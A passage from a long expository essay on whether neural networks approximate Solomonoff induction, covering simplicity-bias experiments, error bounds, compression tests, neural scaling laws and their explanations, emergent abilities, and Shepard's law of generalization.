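Similar theorems exist for programs. A transformer reads a limited window of tokens and produces the next one. If it writes intermediate results into the window and reads them back, it can carry out a long calculation. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2026) that a transformer with a fixed number of bits can simulate any given computer program in this way, on inputs of any length. Earlier proofs needed more parameters or more precise numbers for longer inputs.

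The main condition is that the context window must grow with the memory the program uses. A calculation that uses a million symbols of memory needs a window of roughly a million tokens. The transformer must also be allowed to write as many intermediate steps as the program takes.

This matters for the comparison with Solomonoff, because a network that always stopped after a fixed number of steps couldn't run most of the programs in his mixture. But the proof constructs the parameters to imitate a known machine. It doesn't show that training on text would find them, or that a trained transformer would give short programs more weight than long ones.

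### A preference for simple functions

Mingard and colleagues measured which functions untrained neural networks tend to compute. Their networks take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 binary digits fully describes a function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so they estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives lower scores to lists that repeat earlier patterns.

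The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If all functions were equally likely, nearly every random network would compute a function with no pattern. But in the network with the strongest bias, the probability of each individual function roughly halved with each extra bit. The two effects cancelled, so simple functions as a group came up about as often as complex ones.

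A slightly weaker bias towards simple functions does not offset the larger number of complex ones. If the probability halved only every two bits, functions 100 bits more complex would together be about a million billion (2⁵⁰) times as likely as the simpler ones. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that together they accounted for most of the probability.

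They then trained both versions on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the target was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. Across 1,000 training runs on a target, the strongly biased network typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one learned a more complex function. Both did badly on very complex targets.

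Earlier studies had found this bias but could hardly vary it, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. This experiment is much better evidence because it varied the bias. Mingard and colleagues also accurately predicted which functions the trained networks would reach, using only the training data and how often random parameters produce each function. This suggests that training works roughly like a random choice among the networks that fit the training data.

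The experiment's weak point is its measure of complexity. A short program can generate the first million binary digits of π, but they contain no repetition that a Lempel–Ziv method could use. Mingard and colleagues report similar experimental results with other complexity measures, but Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object to this type of evidence generally. A network and a compression program may agree only because both respond to repetition. The experiment is good evidence that networks prefer regular functions, but it doesn't establish a preference for short programs.

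### Where the preference comes from

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, offer an explanation based on redundancy. Suppose a network has a million parameters, each either 0 or 1, and setting 1,000 of them correctly is enough to produce some simple function, because the function ignores the other units. A random setting then produces that function with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In the same way, Solomonoff's coin tosses produce short programs more often than long ones because short programs fix fewer digits.

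Now suppose someone draws random settings until one fits 70,000 training examples. A function that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs fits them all with a probability below 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁰¹⁵. Each draw is therefore at least about 30,000 times as likely to produce the right function as to produce one this inaccurate that fits every example, so the search almost certainly ends with a function at least 99 percent accurate. The number of examples needed depends on the 1,000 parameters that matter, not on the full million. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for wide networks when a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels.

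A narrow network differs from a short program because it has no loops. A few lines of code can run a cellular automaton for a million steps, but a network without loops needs separate units for every step. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs, and what it implies for practical training methods, which don't draw parameters at random.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, suggests a different mechanism for ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to the result so far. He studies functions for which making the error ten times smaller may require a circuit more than 100 times larger, where 100 is the factor by which the number of samples must grow to get the same improvement when estimating an average by random sampling. In this range, the set of functions computable by circuits within a given size limit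 becomes convex, which means that the average of two functions in the set is also in it. Jacot uses this to define a measure of complexity based on circuit size, which he compares with a weighted sum of the sizes of the network's parameters.

The two measures nearly match, so minimising that sum while fitting the data approximately minimises the size of the circuit. The approximation is loose, because the number of nodes may be about the square of the smallest possible, so a task that needs 1,000 nodes could get a million. The result also depends on training minimising the sum, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet clear that practical methods do.

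### Training on the output of random programs

Li and Teng set out a theory of how a network could also get a preference for short programs from its training data. Each training sequence comes from a source picked at random according to some prior, and the network predicts each symbol from the ones before it. The mixture of all the sources gives the forecasts with the lowest expected log loss. With the earlier three-member mixture, for example, the ideal network would assign probability 33/34 to another 1 after 1111. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network adapts to a new source only through the symbols it reads. If the sources are random programs, the ideal forecasts are Solomonoff's.

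In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine for a limited time and trained several kinds of network on the output. Larger networks predicted better, and the researchers concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues extended the method in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) by letting the generator of random programs evolve together with the network.

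These experiments make it plausible that a network can learn to approximate Solomonoff induction, but chatbots learn mainly from human text. As Zenil and colleagues point out, the preference for short explanations in Grau-Moya's experiment came from the random programs, and the training itself was ordinary. For a model trained on text, the ideal prediction matches what people tend to write next.

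Ebtekar and colleagues add that the random programs can't be the whole explanation either. There are about 10⁷⁷ strings of 256 binary digits, and a training set contains a tiny fraction of them. By the no free lunch argument, a network could fit every training string and still predict anything on the others. Networks that do well on new strings must therefore have had a helpful bias before training.

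### How much error the guarantee survives

Real networks never reach the ideal loss exactly. Li and Teng let η stand for a network's total extra log loss, in bits, on data drawn from the mixture. On a source with prior weight w, they prove that the network's total expected squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The second term shows how bad the failures on rare sources can be. In the table, η is a thousandth of a bit and a source of complexity K has a weight of exactly 2⁻ᴷ. Li and Teng add the errors on both possible symbols, so the limits for the ideal predictor are twice those given earlier.

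| Complexity of the source | Error limit for the ideal predictor | Error limit for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 12 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 1,200 |
| 40 bits | 28 | 1.2 billion |

For infinitely many sources, a network this close to the ideal can do as badly as these limits allow, up to a constant factor, so a better proof could not tighten them by more than that. Its extra error averaged over all sources by weight, however, is at most 0.7η, or less than a thousandth. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks that average over many tasks but still fail on unusual ones.

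One remedy is to give an important group of tasks a larger share of the training data. If the group's share is λ, the second term for that group becomes η/λ. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred makes this term 10,000 times smaller, provided the network gets as close to its new ideal as it did to the old one.

The guarantee soon becomes useless for errors of a more realistic size. A shortfall of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 100 bits over 10,000 tokens. For a group of tasks with a share of one in a thousand, Li and Teng's limit on the extra squared error is then about 70,000, which is more than the 20,000 that the worst possible forecasts could produce.

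The choice of reference machine also matters more for approximate predictors than for the ideal one. If two machines can imitate each other with interpreters of c bits, switching between them adds at most about c bits to the ideal predictor's loss. In Li and Teng's bound for an approximate predictor, the switch can multiply η by as much as 4ᶜ, which is about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-bit interpreter. Their results on learning from limited data assume that test sequences are no longer than the training sequences. The paper appeared in October 2026, so few people can have checked its proofs, which Li and Teng drafted with the help of AI tools.

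### Compressing pictures with a language model

A good predictor is a good compressor, so one way to test a language model's generality is to have it compress something other than text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues did this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024) with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for FLAC, a format designed for sound.

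The model's parameters didn't change during the test, so it had to pick up the patterns of each file from the part it had already read. This is impressive evidence that it can predict data of different kinds. But the receiver needs a copy of the model to decode the files, and 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each test collection was about one gigabyte, so if we count the model, the compressed photographs take up about 140 times as much space as the originals. At the same rates, Chinchilla would have to compress more than 900 gigabytes of photographs before the space it saved over PNG exceeded the size of the model.

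Whether to count the model's size depends on the question. Chinchilla doesn't have to be sent to someone who already has it, much as a learner with a store of background information needs only a short command to fetch a program from it. But Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of the whole program, so an argument that Chinchilla has found short programs for photographs must count its parameters.

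Zenil and colleagues also question whether compression reveals how a predictor works. They took 48 short rules for producing binary sequences, gave several predictors the first 16 digits of each sequence, and scored them on the next 64. Context tree weighting, the compression method used in the AIXI approximation, had a log loss of 0.81 bits per digit, compared with 6.89 for a small transformer. Yet both guessed only about 54 percent of the digits correctly. A predictor that averaged over all the candidate rules consistent with the first 16 digits guessed 75 percent correctly.

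The transformer had only those 16 digits to learn from, so we can infer little about large language models from the comparison. It does show that a predictor can reach a lower loss without having found the rule. The average also did worse, at 65 percent, when shorter rules had more weight than when all rules had the same weight, which is awkward for Solomonoff's theory.

### Does a lower loss bring a model closer to Solomonoff?

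Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei made the strongest theoretical case for language models in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Zenil and colleagues describe how it works. Take a trained model, add a decoder, and add the compressed version of a string x. Together they form a program that prints x. If the model and decoder take c bits, the program's length is c plus the model's log loss on x, up to rounding. Solomonoff's sum includes this program, so

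M(x) ≥ 2^(−c − loss on x)

Training lowers the loss, which shortens the program and raises the lower limit on M(x). Zenil and colleagues accept this part. But an ordinary file compressor, or a model that always predicts fifty-fifty, also sets a lower limit on M(x), because Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable predictor.

Wan and Mei's argument that the model's forecasts resemble Solomonoff's requires the programs built from the model to supply nearly all of M(x). If those programs supplied only 1 percent, better training might double their share to 2 percent, but the other 98 percent would still determine what M predicts next. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of the argument states this assumption explicitly. Nobody can check the assumption directly because M(x) is uncomputable.

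Zenil and colleagues base their own argument on which forecasts log loss rewards. If, in some context, 70 percent of the training texts continue with one word and 30 percent with another, the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives the two words probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, regardless of the length of the programs that produce them. More computing power brings the model closer to those proportions, but the loss gives no extra weight to short programs. Zenil and colleagues concede that a network might still learn to apply such weights internally. Their argument therefore shows that training on log loss doesn't guarantee an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim, which they need measurements to support.

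### Measuring language models against a small ideal

They measured 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. They replaced Solomonoff's predictor with a small version that they could compute exactly. It combines 177,591 rules for sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, giving more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. Repeating one digit forever takes 3.58 bits to describe, repeating "01" takes 6.17, and a rule that derives each digit from the previous two takes 20.43.

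The comparison uses a simple predictor, the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which only counts how often each digit has appeared and adds one half to each count. After 0, 0, 1, it gives another 0 a probability of 2.5/4.5, or 56 percent. If a mixture gives this rule a weight of 0.10, the mixture bound guarantees that the mixture's total code length never exceeds the rule's by more than 3.32 bits.

None of the language models stayed within that limit. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best model fell 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst model 128 bits. When Zenil and colleagues followed some models for 256 digits, the three closest to the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind, but at a slowing rate.

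The limit of 3.32 bits comes from the weight of 0.10 that Zenil and colleagues chose, not from Solomonoff induction itself. In an ordinary programming language, the counting rule might take a few hundred bits to write. The limit for Solomonoff's predictor on a machine based on that language would then be a few hundred bits, and even the worst language model stayed within that over 24 digits. The models that kept falling behind are better evidence, because Solomonoff's predictor can't keep falling further behind a computable rival forever. But 256 digits are too few to show what happens in the long run.

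Another test checked whether the models' forecasts could come from any weighted mixture of the 177,591 rules. In 80 of 91 trials they could not, and in the other 11 the models' answers varied too much between repeated readings to tell. Solomonoff's predictor would also fail this test, because it includes programs outside the list and gives some probability to sequences that none of the listed rules produce.

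The measurements also don't show whether larger models come closer to the ideal. A score of 0 means that losses follow description length, as they do in the mixture, and a score of 1 means that they follow the counting rule. In one family of models, the score fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion. In another, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. When Zenil and colleagues put a space after each digit, one model's score fell from 2.47 to −1.74. The measure depends too much on spacing to support a conclusion about scale in either direction.

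Zenil and colleagues say that these results cover only models reading bare digits from this set of rules. They also exempt some of the newest systems, naming Fable and Astra, because they say these no longer rely on statistical prediction alone. Zenil has an interest in the outcome, since the paper recommends the Coding Theorem Method, which he helped develop. The method estimates Solomonoff-style probabilities by running very many small programs.

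### An observation that could decide

Zenil and colleagues also offer the best proposal for settling the dispute. They would test a language model on sequences that are equally hard to compress with ordinary compressors and have the same digit frequencies and amount of local repetition. Only some of the sequences would come from short programs. If the model predicted those clearly better than the others, statistical regularities could not explain the difference. If it predicted both kinds equally badly, its success elsewhere would probably owe little to anything like Solomonoff induction.

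The programs would have to be new to the model, because it may have memorised familiar outputs such as the digits of π. They would also have to be learnable with limited computing power. Failure to predict the output of a secure cryptographic generator, for example, would not distinguish language models from any other real learner.

Success would show that a model can find short programs, but not that it weights them as Solomonoff's theory requires. To test the weights, experimenters could use openings that fit two rules equally well and see which continuation the model prefers. If one rule's program is three bits shorter, its weight is eight times as large, and if it is six bits shorter, 64 times. The model's odds should grow in the same way over many pairs of rules. The experimenters would need to choose the programming language before they saw the results, since someone could design a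 language whose program lengths matched almost any set of odds.

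## Scaling laws and what explains them

Nobody can measure how far a language model is from Solomonoff's predictor, but researchers can train models of many sizes and measure how the loss falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the test loss L follows a power law in whichever resource is in short supply:

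- L = (N₀/N)^0.076 for the number of parameters, N
- L = (D₀/D)^0.095 for the number of training tokens, D
- L = (C₀/C)^0.050 for compute, C, if the builders split it in the best way between a larger network and longer training

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants the researchers fitted to their measurements. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

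The exponents are small. With an exponent of 0.05 for compute, doubling compute cuts the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

### A floor under the loss

These formulas can't hold forever, because they let the loss fall to zero, and nobody can predict every word that people write. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and they also calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at a scale well beyond their experiments. Past that point, the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows for the amount of text in the training run.

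Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor of the text would have, so it remains however large the network is. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

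The two groups disagreed about how to use additional compute. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on little text or a smaller network on more text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

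Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the training setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through looked worse than it would have if the schedule had ended there. They also used mostly smaller networks. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that both recommendations solve the same optimisation problem with different bottlenecks. That may be right mathematically, but Chinchilla's stronger performance at equal compute is good evidence that Hoffmann's recommendation suited models of that size better.

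The formula with a floor also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the data from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the original fit described the data badly.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

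The old values implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. The new values give about 20, which agrees with two other methods Hoffmann's group used. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The published paper had also rounded β too coarsely, and its margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

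The floor changes what the exponents mean. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974 (in natural-log units per token) and Gopher a loss of 2.000, a difference of only 1.3 percent. But the floor accounts for 1.817 of each figure, and the part above it is 14 percent smaller for Chinchilla. If builders always split compute optimally, the part above the floor falls as C^(−0.18), so about 50 times the compute would halve it, though no amount of compute could halve the total loss. A figure for how much loss falls with each doubling of compute therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes the floor.

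### Why the loss follows a power law

*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) explains the exponent by the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A photograph of a face may have thousands of pixels, but most of the differences between such photographs come from a much smaller number, d, of factors such as angle, lighting and expression. The photographs then lie near a d-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images, and a network can divide the surface into cells and use a simple approximation in each.

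Halving the width of the cells in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many cells, and so about 2^d times as many parameters (N). If the network uses a constant value in each cell, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter, so the loss is proportional to N^(−2/d). If it uses a linear function in each cell, and the function it is approximating is smooth, the error falls to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. The exponent is then 4/d, as Sharma and Kaplan predict. By this formula, the exponent of 0.5 that researchers have found for images corresponds to 8 dimensions, and the 0.076 for language to about 53.

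They tested the prediction by measuring d separately, from the distances between similar patterns of activity in a network's last hidden layer. The prediction worked well on artificial tasks in which they could vary d, and they also tested it on image classifiers. For language models, their estimate of d was too uncertain to give more than a lower limit. The measurement also depends on the network as well as the data, because it uses the network's representation of the data.

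Another explanation uses the spectrum of the data. Statisticians can split the variation in a dataset into components and rank them by the share each accounts for. In many natural datasets, the share of the k-th component falls as a power of k. Networks that compute only weighted sums provably learn the largest components first, and other networks may do something similar. If the k-th share is proportional to k^(−1.1), the combined share of all components after the first k is proportional to k^(−0.1), so a network that learns ten times as many components leaves 21 percent less variation unexplained.

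This theory is most precise for kernel methods, which learn by weighting features that stay fixed during training. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues consider it of limited use for language models because these models learn new features as they train.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, or "quanta", starting with those the data require most often. Closing a bracket might be one skill and knowing the capital of Mongolia another. The arithmetic is the same as for the spectrum, with skills in place of components. If the frequency of the k-th skill falls as a power of k, the total loss from all later skills also falls as a power of k. Cagnetta and colleagues report that other researchers have since proved versions of this for several artificial tasks, but there is no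 ready-made list of skills to count for natural language.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, reduced the problem to a learner that only memorises. It sees labelled items, stores them in a table, and makes an error whenever it meets an item that isn't there. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

error = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

because the learner must have missed the item n times and then meet it. With 1,000 equally common items, the error falls exponentially, to 37 percent after 1,000 examples and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. But if the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), as is roughly true of words, the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). An α of 1 gives an exponent of 0.5, and an α of 0.1 gives 0.09, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data.

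That match is only suggestive, since we can choose α to give any exponent below 1. More importantly, a lookup table, which never generalises, can produce the same kind of curve as a language model. Hutter's toy model is therefore a good reason not to treat power laws as a sign that networks are approaching AIXI, which he also invented.

### A fact about learners or about data?

In Hutter's model, the learner stays the same and the data determine the learning curve. Other theories give data a similar role. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) looks at practice more generally, and associates exponential curves with uniform environments and power laws with environments that have many rare situations. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data in which hidden rules build each example level by level,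 like a grammar. For such data, the error stays high until the learner has enough examples to detect the rules, then drops along an S-shaped curve.

The best evidence that the data determine the scaling exponent comes from Cagnetta and colleagues, who predicted the exponent for real text from two measured decay rates, β and γ. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token that more context could remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is the length of the context already given.

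A learner with P training tokens can't detect a link weaker than the chance fluctuations in its data, which are about P^(−1/2) in size. If the link between tokens n apart weakens as n^(−β), the longest useful context is n = P^(1/(2β)). If the loss above the floor falls as n^(−γ) with context length, it should then fall as P^(−γ/(2β)) with the amount of data. For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, 100 times the data would make the useful context ten times longer and halve the loss above the floor.

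Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. For both collections, the formula closely matched the learning curves of two transformer designs, without any constants adjusted to fit those curves. Simon and colleagues knew of no framework that could reliably predict exponents in advance, and the formula is a partial exception. It covers only the effect of more data, on fairly small collections. It also depends on neural networks, because counting long contexts directly is impossible and Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to estimate γ.

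Their theory still depends on the learner, which they assume quickly makes good use of any context short enough to help. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and simple tables of word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast. They also cite work in which power laws appeared without any obvious power law in the data, for example when networks learned random walks on graphs. In another study, power laws arose because networks pack many features into the same units.

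Changing the learner often moves the curve without changing its slope much. Sharma and Kaplan note that LSTMs, an older type of network, have about the same exponent as transformers over a large range of sizes, but their loss is higher by a constant factor. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which start from noise or blanks and fill in the text over several passes. For both, the best network size and amount of data grow at similar rates with compute, but a diffusion model needs 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla recommendation. Data quality also affects the best ratio of tokens to parameters, according to work that Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

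So the data largely determine the exponent, but only for learners good enough to exploit them. This supports the limited claim that many learners share a type of curve, with a different slope for each kind of data. It gives little support to the idea that one constant governs learning everywhere.

### Where the curves bend

Even for one kind of data, the simple formulas have limits. Kaplan and colleagues saw a lump in their compute curve where the best network changed from one layer to two, and left the one-layer networks out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best network size grew slightly more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that when the formula is fitted only to the smaller runs,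 its predictions for the larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can bend. With a single resource x and one bend, a simple version is

L = b × x^(−c) / (1 + x^h/d)

When x^h is much smaller than d, the loss falls with exponent c. When x^h is much larger than d, the exponent is c + h. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like two straight lines joined smoothly. The full formula allows many bends and several resources at once. It also has terms for the floor, the score of random guessing, and changes that help at first and then hurt, such as raising the learning rate or repeating training data too often.

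They fitted this formula and its rivals to smaller runs and tested how well each predicted larger ones. The new formula was most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. In one language test, the network size, the total number of training tokens and the number of distinct tokens varied together. The new formula's typical error in that test was about 0.8 percent, compared with 6 percent for an older formula that also allows for repeated data.

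These forecasts are impressive, but the formula is too flexible to be a strong candidate for a law. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough bends, it can approximate any positive continuous function over a limited range. No measured curve could therefore refute the general form, although a measurement can refute a particular fitted version, such as one that predicts a loss of 2.1 for a network ten times larger. Three of the rival formulas were simplified versions of the new one and equally flexible, so its better predictions suggest that the extra structure reflects something real about how networks learn.

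A bend is also hard to predict. In one experiment, a network reads 40 binary digits and has to learn whether the number of 1s among four of them is odd, without being told which four. Its loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, and then falls. The formula predicted the later part of the curve accurately, but Caballero and colleagues found that this works only if some of the fitted measurements lie close enough to the bend. This was true even in a simulation with no noise. We can therefore infer little from a long straight stretch about what happens far beyond it.

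### Practice with rewards and repeated attempts

The formulas of 2020 and 2022 describe models learning to predict text. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and by letting models use more computation on each question. Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates accurately for both methods. This is evidence that these improvements are regular too, but the formula is flexible enough to fit curves whose shapes and exponents differ from those for text.

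A model can use more computing on a problem by attempting it several times. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) adapts Hutter's memorising learner to this case. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law. It is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. The decline slows because the easy problems are solved early, so the remaining failures come increasingly from hard ones.

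Here too, the mix of problems produces the power law, and the model doesn't improve. A problem also counts as solved in this calculation if any attempt succeeds, so someone or something has to recognise the right answer. That is easy when the answer is a program with a complete set of tests, and much harder when it is a business plan.

### Is intelligence the logarithm of resources?

In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He listed the main resources as training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold, so by this formula, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much intelligence as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion.

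A power law with a small exponent looks very much like this at first. The expression C^(−0.05) is close to 1 − 0.05 × ln C as long as 0.05 × ln C is small. If the loss starts at 1, the two compare as follows:

| Compute | Loss under the power law | Loss under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 million times | 0.50 | 0.31 |
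| 1 billion times | 0.35 | −0.04 |

A power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart when measurements of loss span only a factor of 10 or 100 in compute. At a billion times the compute, the logarithm gives a negative loss, which is impossible.

But Altman's formula is about intelligence, and there is no agreed way to convert loss into intelligence. Suppose compute increases a millionfold and loss follows the power law. If we define intelligence as the amount by which the loss has fallen, the gain is 0.50 and can never exceed 1, however much compute is added. If we define it as minus the logarithm of the loss, the gain is 0.69, and Altman's formula is exactly right for any amount of compute. If we define it as 1 divided by the loss, the gain is 1.00, and intelligence grows faster than the logarithm of compute. For a tenfold increase, all three definitions give a gain of 0.11 or 0.12. We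 can't choose between them from the scaling curves alone. Capability indices, which combine many benchmark scores into one number, are an attempt to supply the missing measure of intelligence.

Because the loss has a floor, there is also a choice between using the total loss and using only the part above the floor. As the loss approaches the floor, the negative logarithm of the total loss levels off, while the negative logarithm of the part above the floor keeps rising.

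Treating resources as a single quantity also hides that one can't fully replace another. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, which would fall only to 1.892 with unlimited parameters and the same text. Altman's rule could therefore hold only if the resources grow in suitable proportions. It also leaves out better algorithms, which raise effective compute without extra hardware. The rule is a reasonable summary of diminishing returns, but the curves don't support calling it a law of intelligence.

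### Lower loss and new abilities

The weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls predictably with compute, has held up well within the limits above. The strong hypothesis, that new abilities appear as the loss falls, needs a further argument. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take one from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who argued that predicting the next word well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. For instance, if a text describes a chess position and then the next move, a model that can play chess has an advantage in predicting that move. But a small fall in loss need not bring understanding, because a model can also lower its loss by learning which spellings are common.

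In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included following a logical argument and understanding figures of speech. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this definition is too broad, because a child's language would also be emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that an emergent ability should also appear sharply and unpredictably. They argued that many apparent cases come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier example of five-digit sums.

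They found that the arithmetic scores of OpenAI's GPT models jumped under such scoring, but improved smoothly when the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the answer. They also created apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a harsher score. This is strong evidence that scoring can produce sudden emergence, since the researchers made it disappear in one case and appear in another without changing what the networks could do.

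Jumps that come from the scoring can still matter. Someone who needs a correct bank balance gains little from a model that gets four digits out of five. Some jumps also have other causes. In the task with 40 binary digits, the loss itself stays flat and then falls, so a score that gave partial credit wouldn't reveal earlier progress.

A loss curve can also stay smooth through sudden changes in ability because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on that token from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice. If networks learn separate skills in order of frequency, thousands of such drops could add up to a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point by comparison with economic growth, which can be steady overall without showing which technologies lie behind it.

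Caballero and colleagues partly supply the refutable forecasts of ability that the strong hypothesis lacks. They predicted the error rates of larger models on a group of common-sense reasoning tests, and their predictions were typically off by 1 or 2 percent of the error rate itself. Error rates on these tests are closer to a measure of ability than loss is. But smaller models had already made measurable progress on the tests. When smaller models' scores show no sign of an ability, the formula has no data near the bend in the curve to fit, so it can't predict when the ability will appear.

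## Other candidate laws of learning in brains and machines

Researchers have also looked for universal laws in how animals react to things they have never encountered, in what living things must do to stay alive, and inside trained neural networks. These proposals don't start from program length, so they could hold even if real learners have little in common with Solomonoff's predictor.

### How far a lesson extends

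If a bird gets sick after eating a butterfly, it will avoid others that look similar. No two butterflies look exactly alike, so the bird has to generalize, and it can go wrong by avoiding too few butterflies or too many. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the probability of treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

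g = e^(−d)

The probability is 37 percent at a distance of 1, 14 percent at 2 and 5 percent at 3. Shepard meant distance in a "psychological space", which can differ from physical distance. For example, red and violet light are at opposite ends of the spectrum, but they look more similar to each other than to green.

Psychologists work out these distances from people's mistakes. In a typical experiment, participants try to identify each stimulus in a set, and the researchers record how often they answer y when the stimulus was x, which we can write as p(y|x). Shepard measured generalization between x and y as

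G = √[ p(y|x) × p(x|y) / ( p(x|x) × p(y|y) ) ]

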